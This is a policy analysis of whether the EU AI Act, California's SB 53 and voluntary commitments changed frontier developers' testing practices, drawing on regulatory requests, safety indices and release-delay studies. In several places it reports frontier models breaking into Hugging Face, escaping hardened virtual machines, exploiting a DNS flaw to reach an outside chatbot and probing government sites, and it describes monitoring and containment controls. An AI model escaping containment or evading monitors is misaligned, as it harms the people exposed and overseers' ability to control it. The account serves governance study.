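On a strict reading of the EU's AI Act, the duties to evaluate models, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity do not apply to a model that has never left the laboratory. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains the definitions on which these duties depend. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is a company that places a general-purpose model on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use.

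Some lawyers agree that the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. People familiar with the Commission's plans also suggested a way around the exemption, telling Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's decision to continue the evaluation after the warning signs in May would be relevant to that theory, because the company had new information about the risk and two months to act on it.

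Some duties clearly begin before release, which gives the broader reading some support. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the Code's signatories promise to run lighter tests during development. These rules would make little sense if the law did not apply to a model until its release. But neither comes close to explicitly requiring providers to contain a model during testing.

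The answer may also depend on which model was responsible. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, identifies one of the two models as Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, while Constantin reports that European rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames for the breach. OpenAI would struggle to describe a model already on sale in Europe as research before market entry, so the exemption would fit an unreleased prototype much better.

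OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the AI Office about Hugging Face. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the EU AI Act required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The report is some evidence that OpenAI took the European procedure seriously, but lawyers disagree on whether the company was obeying the law or going beyond it.

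OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", that came to light later. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. Until the Commission or a court settles that, companies have a lot of freedom to decide which incidents to report.

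#### What SB 53 required

California's statute has no general exemption for unreleased models, but its main disclosure duties start at deployment, as Huxiu also notes.

The duty to report incidents depends on harm. As Quiroz-Gutierrez summarises it, a company must alert the state within 15 days when unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over it leads to injury or damage, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A model could break into many companies' systems without hurting anyone. The Hugging Face break-in was plainly a loss of control, so OpenAI's duty to report it would depend on whether it caused the kind of harm the statute covers.

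| Duty | Does it reach a model under test? | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: assess and reduce systemic risk | Disputed | The Commission has asked for information |
| AI Act: report serious incidents | Disputed | OpenAI filed a report |
| SB 53: publish a report at release | No | The test did not trigger it |
| SB 53: report critical safety incidents | Yes, if the harm qualifies | Depends on the damage; any report is confidential |
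| SB 53: summarise risks from internal use | Yes, if testing counts as internal use | Any summary is confidential |
| SB 53: follow the published framework | Only as far as the framework does | OpenAI's covers internal use "in some cases" |

None of the Californian duties specifies how a developer must contain a model during a test. OpenAI appears to agree that this is a gap, because in August 2026 it asked California to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, to catch serious incidents such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

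OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and it may have commercial reasons for changing its mind. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could give OpenAI an advantage over smaller competitors, but he also thought the protections might be necessary.

### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55.

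Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but did not name them. The Commission had not written to every provider, she said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, because it was already in close dialogue with some. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the reported recipients. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, and some later accounts, including Huxiu's, combine them with the recipients of the safety requests, which makes the safety inquiry look larger than it probably was.

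The safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mondaq also lists questions about cyber tests, safeguards against unsanctioned actions, and the company's response when a model escapes containment. The question about evaluators' access is especially useful because companies rarely say in public documents how much access testers had.

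OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. On the same day, the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting about models escaping control and the growing difficulty of monitoring them, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

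*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the best account of the Commission's questions about the incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Both companies replied, but their answers are not public. In early December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, finding or fine against either company over the incidents.

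### Powers and staff

If the Commission opens proceedings, its main powers are to demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, run its own evaluations under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). It can also require access to a model, restrict, withdraw or recall it, and impose fines. Companies must answer a formal request. If one does not, the Commission can issue another and then fine the company for failing to reply, according to Euractiv.

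Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned the power to recall models on 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's agents. He also said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This overstated the Commission's progress, since it had only sent letters. A month later, some of the rules it would need to impose fines were still in draft. Under the draft, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for a fine, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Companies could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

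The AI Office has few people to do this work. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in July. They have to supervise every provider of a model with systemic risk, whereas METR has six people working inside Anthropic alone. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may bring in information its staff could not find themselves.

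More staff would solve only part of the problem. Martino Lena points out that the Office has little power over how providers define safety, what they accept as a conclusive evaluation or when they stop testing. It can obtain every document behind such a decision but has no agreed standard for judging the decision wrong. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. In a November open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the signatories asked instead for the capacity to verify what companies declare, such as their evaluation results and use of computing power. The letter's proposal seems more urgent, because knowing what choices a company made is not much use to a regulator that cannot check the results behind them.

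### Before and after the power to fine

The Commission's enforcement powers began exactly a year after the duties, so comparing companies' behavior in Europe before and after that date is a rough test of whether they respond to a legal duty or only to the threat of a penalty. The same comparison is not possible for SB 53, because its duties and penalties took effect on the same day.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could engage with companies only informally during the first year. The office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and Mätzler found its approach "very cooperative". The European Commission planned to continue these dialogues after August 2026 and keep them as its preferred tool, writing in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that "in one important way, nothing changes in August".

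Some of the clearest changes came early in that year. Google DeepMind introduced its manipulation threshold seven weeks after the duties began, and published risk results with Gemini 3 Pro two months later. European regulators could not yet have fined it if it had done neither. The company knew that fines were coming, and a firm that expects to deal with a regulator for years has reasons to start well, but the duty seems to have been enough to prompt these changes before fines were possible.

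Some developers still fell short. Within weeks of the duties taking effect, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded the company's own limit. About a third of the training-data summaries that the AI Accountability Lab expected were still missing a year later, and Virkkunen said that some of the companies that received the Commission's copyright requests had not published one.

OpenAI made its written changes closer to the date when enforcement could begin. It published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, nine months after the European duties began and about two months before the Commission could enforce them. On 31 July, two days before that enforcement date, Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported on OpenAI's public account of how its practices matched the Code. The approaching date probably encouraged the July account, but it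 explains the May framework less convincingly, since the framework also had to satisfy SB 53.

Changes in conduct after 2 August are much harder to attribute to enforcement. OpenAI tightened security around its tests that summer, but it had a break-in to respond to by then and would probably have made the same change without the AI Office's new powers. The power to compel answers has had one visible effect, on what the regulator knows. When the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents inadequate in October, it could demand better answers, which it could not have done in the first year.

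## Separating the effect of law from other causes

When a developer changes its testing soon after a legal duty begins, it is tempting to credit the law, but developers had several other reasons to change in 2025 and 2026. To credit the law, one has to accept four claims:

1. The developer changed its practice after the duty began.
2. The change matches something that this law required and that other laws and voluntary codes did not.
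3. The developer would not have made the change without the law.
4. The law did more than write down what developers were already doing.

### Where the argument can fail

Comparing developers' behavior before and after a law's start date can mislead, because companies prepare in advance. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Developers then had three months to prepare, and Anthropic published its compliance framework thirteen days before the law took effect. A simple before-and-after comparison would count that framework, one of the clearest responses to SB 53, as something Anthropic did without the law. The Future of Life Institute saw early compliance more widely, with five developers publishing or updating fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

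Counting early compliance as an effect of the law can also give the law too much credit. European lawmakers were already reworking the AI Act to cover generative models in 2023, so almost any safety measure since then could be mistaken for preparation. It seems fair to count an early change only if the company tied it to the law or borrowed the law's wording. Anthropic's framework names SB 53, and Zhu found that its promise to justify material changes within 30 days follows the statute almost word for word. OpenAI did the opposite of preparing for the EU duties when it dropped persuasion from its tracked risks four months before they began.

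Changes that match only one law are rare, partly because legislators removed many of the demands that went beyond existing practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report comparing nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI, describes some of these deletions. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and none of the newer state bills included that requirement. Legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025, then took it out of the final text. New York's lawmakers dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition. Even if SB 53 had influenced developers a good deal, few changes would therefore match it alone. The Code contains more requirements that the other laws lack, but a developer's practices can match these partly by coincidence. Google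 DeepMind's manipulation tests, for example, drew on research from 2024, before the Code was published.

Researchers cannot observe what a company would have done without the law. They usually compare it with a similar company that the law does not cover, but each of these laws took effect for all the leading American developers at once. A company may also have had two reasons to run a test, each sufficient on its own. If it needs a hacking test to set its own safeguards and must also report one to the AI Office, it would probably run the test even if one of those reasons disappeared.

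California's legislators, like New York's, acknowledged that the major developers already had safety frameworks, in a finding that *OmniCompliance-100K* reproduces. This is the best evidence that California's law copied existing practice. Brookings notes that Anthropic endorsed the final bill and said its requirements largely matched what the company already did. Companies also influenced legislators. Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law to inform the state bills while they were under debate, and CSIS describes the whole process as "coevolution".

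Copying a practice into law can still have an effect, because it makes the practice harder to abandon. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the report it had promised, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. If reporting would have declined in the same way without SB 53, then the law is part of the reason a system card looks the same in 2026 as in 2025. This is the best argument that the laws matter more than the visible changes suggest, but it is very hard to test because it depends on what developers would have done without them.

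### What developers had already promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for biological, cyber and other risks, using both staff and outsiders, and to report publicly on capabilities and safety. Nine more companies joined later. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

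In 2023, the UK government recommended that developers assess risks thoroughly, set thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each threshold and be ready to pause if those safeguards were missing. SB 53 requires less, since it lets developers choose their own thresholds and the consequences of reaching them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the 16 companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only when a company's own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each case separately and agreed 75.6 per cent of the time, and the whole team resolved their disagreements.

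The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Meta 67, while Apple came last with 13. Every company reported its models' capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitments, and only they had shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US institute. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, although some may have kept their security measures secret for good reason.

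These scores measure what companies did, which they might have done without making a commitment. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment. Similar reporting on laws would help separate their effect from other causes.

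It is also unclear how much the Seoul commitments of 2024 changed what companies did. Twenty companies signed them, according to CSIS, but only twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, so at least eight signatories had not. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress before the Paris summit, it mainly cited its Preparedness Framework, which it had published in December 2023, five months before Seoul. Anthropic's framework is older still. At Seoul, those two companies mostly committed to something they already had. The commitments more plausibly prompted companies such as Meta and xAI, which published their first frameworks after the summit.

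Voluntary practice explains why the leading developers had frameworks and dangerous-capability tests before August 2025. It explains less well why slower companies caught up afterwards, because those companies had already ignored a promise for months.

### Reputation, investors and lawsuits

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links this to employees' resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers, and disclosures about agents escaping their test environments. Reputation mattered, but mostly because of what the models had done. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. This may have made it easier to slow down,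 though there is no direct evidence that it influenced the company's decisions about training.

Lawsuits don't explain most of the changes in model evaluation well. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against OpenAI, Google and others, in which families allege that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. A jury finding over children's safety cost Meta $375 million. Such cases give companies a strong reason to test how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager, but little reason to test whether it can build an exploit for Chrome. They may also discourage companies from publishing bad results.

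The evidence on investors is weaker. Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that OpenAI's support for a stronger SB 53 could reassure investors after the Hugging Face break-in. This is plausible, but it does not show that investors asked for any particular test.

### Stronger models and the incidents they caused

Stronger models made the old hacking tests too easy, and they also changed release decisions. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 after finding that it could discover and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The White House, which had opposed AI regulation until then, briefly considered requiring a government review of such models before release, but the order it issued in June made the review voluntary. Both Anthropic's restriction and the government's change of position can be explained without SB 53.

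Improvements in model capabilities complicate any comparison over time. More capable models give developers a reason to test more thoroughly and politicians a reason to regulate, so testing and regulation can increase together even if neither affects the other.

#### OpenAI after the break-in

The clearest changes in conduct in 2026 followed incidents at OpenAI. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold.

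Before the incident, OpenAI had not monitored all training runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs and evaluations involving models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. A company would not normally accept that cost just to describe its safety better.

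A second pause began on 20 September. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's later account, an agent in training had exploited a faulty setting in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

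Press reports at the time instead tied OpenAI's training pause to its agents' unexpected behavior on federal websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed this behavior. The order of the announcements was a poor guide to the cause, even for an event this recent and well covered.

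OpenAI made several further changes that autumn:

- On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The worry was unauthorised behaviour.
- The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A full safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, remained "an aspirational north star".
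- In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline training environments that the company's strongest models had tried to break out of. Those models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and reach the internet.
- In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, and a central control can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞.

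The content of these measures suggests that the incidents prompted them. In July, the models used a shared service for managing software packages to post messages and reach the internet, and OpenAI later removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The company cited the break-in and early signs that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber risk as reasons for the August pause, and did not cite a legal duty.

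Goyal and colleagues report that the break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53 because the law defines critical safety incidents too narrowly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, six days after OpenAI announced the first pause. New federal rules did not look imminent. During the second pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

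The law may still have had some effect. OpenAI applied a rule to Astra that requires safeguards during development. The rule comes from the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, so it predates the legal duties. If California's attorney general can enforce any of that framework, as OpenAI's cross-references might allow, ignoring the rule would have been riskier in 2026 than in 2025. But the written policy and a recent break-in would probably have been enough to make OpenAI apply the safeguards without the law.

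The incidents also changed what OpenAI wanted from the law. In 2025 it had warned Newsom about the burden on smaller companies, writing that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb the costs of compliance. On 21 August 2026 it asked for SB 53 to require monitoring during development, three days after announcing such monitoring itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* made a similar case in October, citing the company's own incidents as proof that the whole industry needed stronger standards. If California agrees, the new rule will again require what OpenAI already does, so any effect would have to show up at its competitors.

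### Companies under different duties

Meta declined to sign the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Mistral, a European company, signed all of it. The leading Chinese developers work mainly under Chinese rules. Comparing these developers might offer some test of the laws' effect, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades them all on the same scale.

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The Institute gathered public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas.

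| Company | Overall score | Overall grade since winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Unchanged | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Slightly lower | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Unchanged | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | Higher | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Lower | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Unchanged | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | Lower | D- | D |
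| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Lower | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | New to the Index | F | F |

OpenAI's fall may only be due to rounding, because the Index lists the company's score of 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

The pattern in the table probably reflects differences between the companies that long predate the laws, rather than regulation making companies worse. Mistral, the only European company, came last. Meta refused the Code and improved, while xAI accepted its safety chapter and got worse. But Anthropic already had a safety framework in 2023, and Mistral still hasn't published one. Mistral may have little to publish under the Code's safety chapter if none of its models counts as posing systemic risk, and anything it has filed with the AI Office would be confidential.

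The size of the gap between the signatories and Meta depends on whether Mistral is included. The four American signatories average 1.90, compared with Meta's 1.32. Including Mistral lowers the signatories' average to 1.59, which removes more than half of the gap.

The Index has other features that make it unsuitable for measuring the effect of a law. Signing the Code is one of the indicators, so a signatory can gain credit without changing anything else. The reviewers also saw a summary of what the Code and the state laws require, which may have influenced what they looked for. The overall grade covers matters such as military work and whistleblowing, and two indicators were new in this edition, so a company's grade could fall even if its model evaluations improved. For the first time since the Index began, xAI did not return the survey. The evidence also predates the Commission's power to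 impose fines.

The three Chinese companies all failed on risk assessment, and none has published a safety framework. Western law cannot explain the whole difference, because the American companies' frameworks came before the laws. The Chinese companies are also not a strictly unregulated comparison group, since the AI Act can apply to their models on the European market. Z.ai told the Institute that it relies on government guidance for the most extreme risks, which one reviewer called "complete passivity". This reliance may reflect a system in which companies wait for the state to set the rules.

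Meta added 57 commitments to its framework in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect, and also ran more tests. The Code cannot directly explain these improvements, but SB 53 and Article 55 both applied to Meta. Meta was also under pressure because it was releasing a much stronger model, and xAI did not improve overall even though SB 53 applied to it too. At most, SB 53 encouraged Meta to make changes it was already ready to make.

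### One set of tests, many release dates

Comparing countries is no better at isolating the law's effect on model evaluations, because a developer usually tests a model once and sells the same model everywhere. If the Code led Google DeepMind to test Gemini for manipulation, the model sold to American customers had gone through the same test. A comparison of European and American testing would therefore find no difference, even if European law had caused all of the testing.

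Release dates vary between markets. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in late 2024, but it was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025, which Fortune (2025) blamed on regulation. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, with the United States as the baseline. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7 per cent in the UK (about 26).

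Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. Delays kept Europeans from the best model available only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late.

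This is good evidence that law can change what frontier developers do, but it provides little evidence about the AI Act's effect. The title of Figueiredo (2026), *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, summarizes the finding, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any releases. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the eight-year period, and the Commission had no power to enforce them during that time.

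GovAI attributes the gap of four percentage points to how data protection law is applied, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of European AI regulation either. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but GovAI points to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. This suggests that developers respond to how a regulator behaves as well as to the text of a law. If so, the first year of the AI Act was a weak test of what the Act can do, because the AI Office could only make requests.

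In the first five months of 2026, these companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. They may have completed the EU's risk assessments on time or done little extra work. A company might also have postponed a release worldwide to finish its European paperwork, but that delay would not appear in the study's results, which measure only the gap in release dates between markets. Release dates also don't indicate how good the tests were. By June, American export controls had become a bigger obstacle for Europeans than European law, after the controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable and the restricted version of Mythos.

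### How much of each change to credit to law

Even a law with a specific requirement can be hard to evaluate if companies decide whether it applies to them. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an annual bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary and notify applicants. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. They could not conclude that the rest had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether their tools are covered. Nearly all the published audits reported results better than the level usually treated as a warning sign of discrimination, perhaps because employers with worse results had decided that the law did not apply. Frontier developers have similar discretion when they decide whether an upgrade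 counts as a new model.

In the table below, "strong" means that a company's own words or a distinctive requirement link the change to a law and no other cause explains the change equally well. "Moderate" means that the timing and content of the change fit a law, but another cause may have been enough to produce it. "Weak" means that another cause explains the change better or that the change itself is uncertain.

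| Observed change | Link to law | Main rival explanation | Attribution to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate legal frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI | Both companies say they wrote them for legal duties | None of similar weight | Strong |
| Public summaries of training data | Only the AI Act requires them, and companies had kept this information secret | None of similar weight, though a third of the expected summaries were missing | Strong |
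| Manipulation added to Anthropic's and OpenAI's legal frameworks | Only the Code requires it | Earlier research on persuasion | Strong, for the documents |
| Microsoft's framework reviews cut from every six months to every twelve | Its changelog cites regulatory obligations | Convenience | Strong, but the promise became weaker |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold and tests | Only the Code requires them; they began within months of the duty | Its own research from 2024 | Moderate |
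| Google's reports published at release | The Code requires a Model Report by that date | Public criticism in spring 2025 | Moderate |
| Risk results from Meta and xAI | AI Act duties, then SB 53 | Stronger models; pressure to match competitors | Moderate |
| Meta's 57 new framework commitments | Came three months after SB 53 took effect | A much stronger model | Moderate to weak |
| Harder biological and cyber tests | The Code requires state-of-the-art methods | Models had outgrown the old tests | Weak |
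| Fuller elicitation | The Code requires it | Longer and harder tasks; the improvement itself is uncertain | Weak |
| More outside testing before release | The Code requires it, with exceptions | Existing partnerships and government agreements | Weak |
| METR's access inside Anthropic | No law requires it | Anthropic's own pledge and the White House accord | Weak |
| OpenAI's pauses, containment and monitoring | Possible pressure to follow its own framework | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber capability | Weak |
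| Weaker promises to pause | Possible fear of liability | Competition; some changes came before the laws | Weak |
| Late or missing releases in the EU | Data protection law in most cases | Computing power and product readiness | Strong for data protection law; weak for the AI Act |
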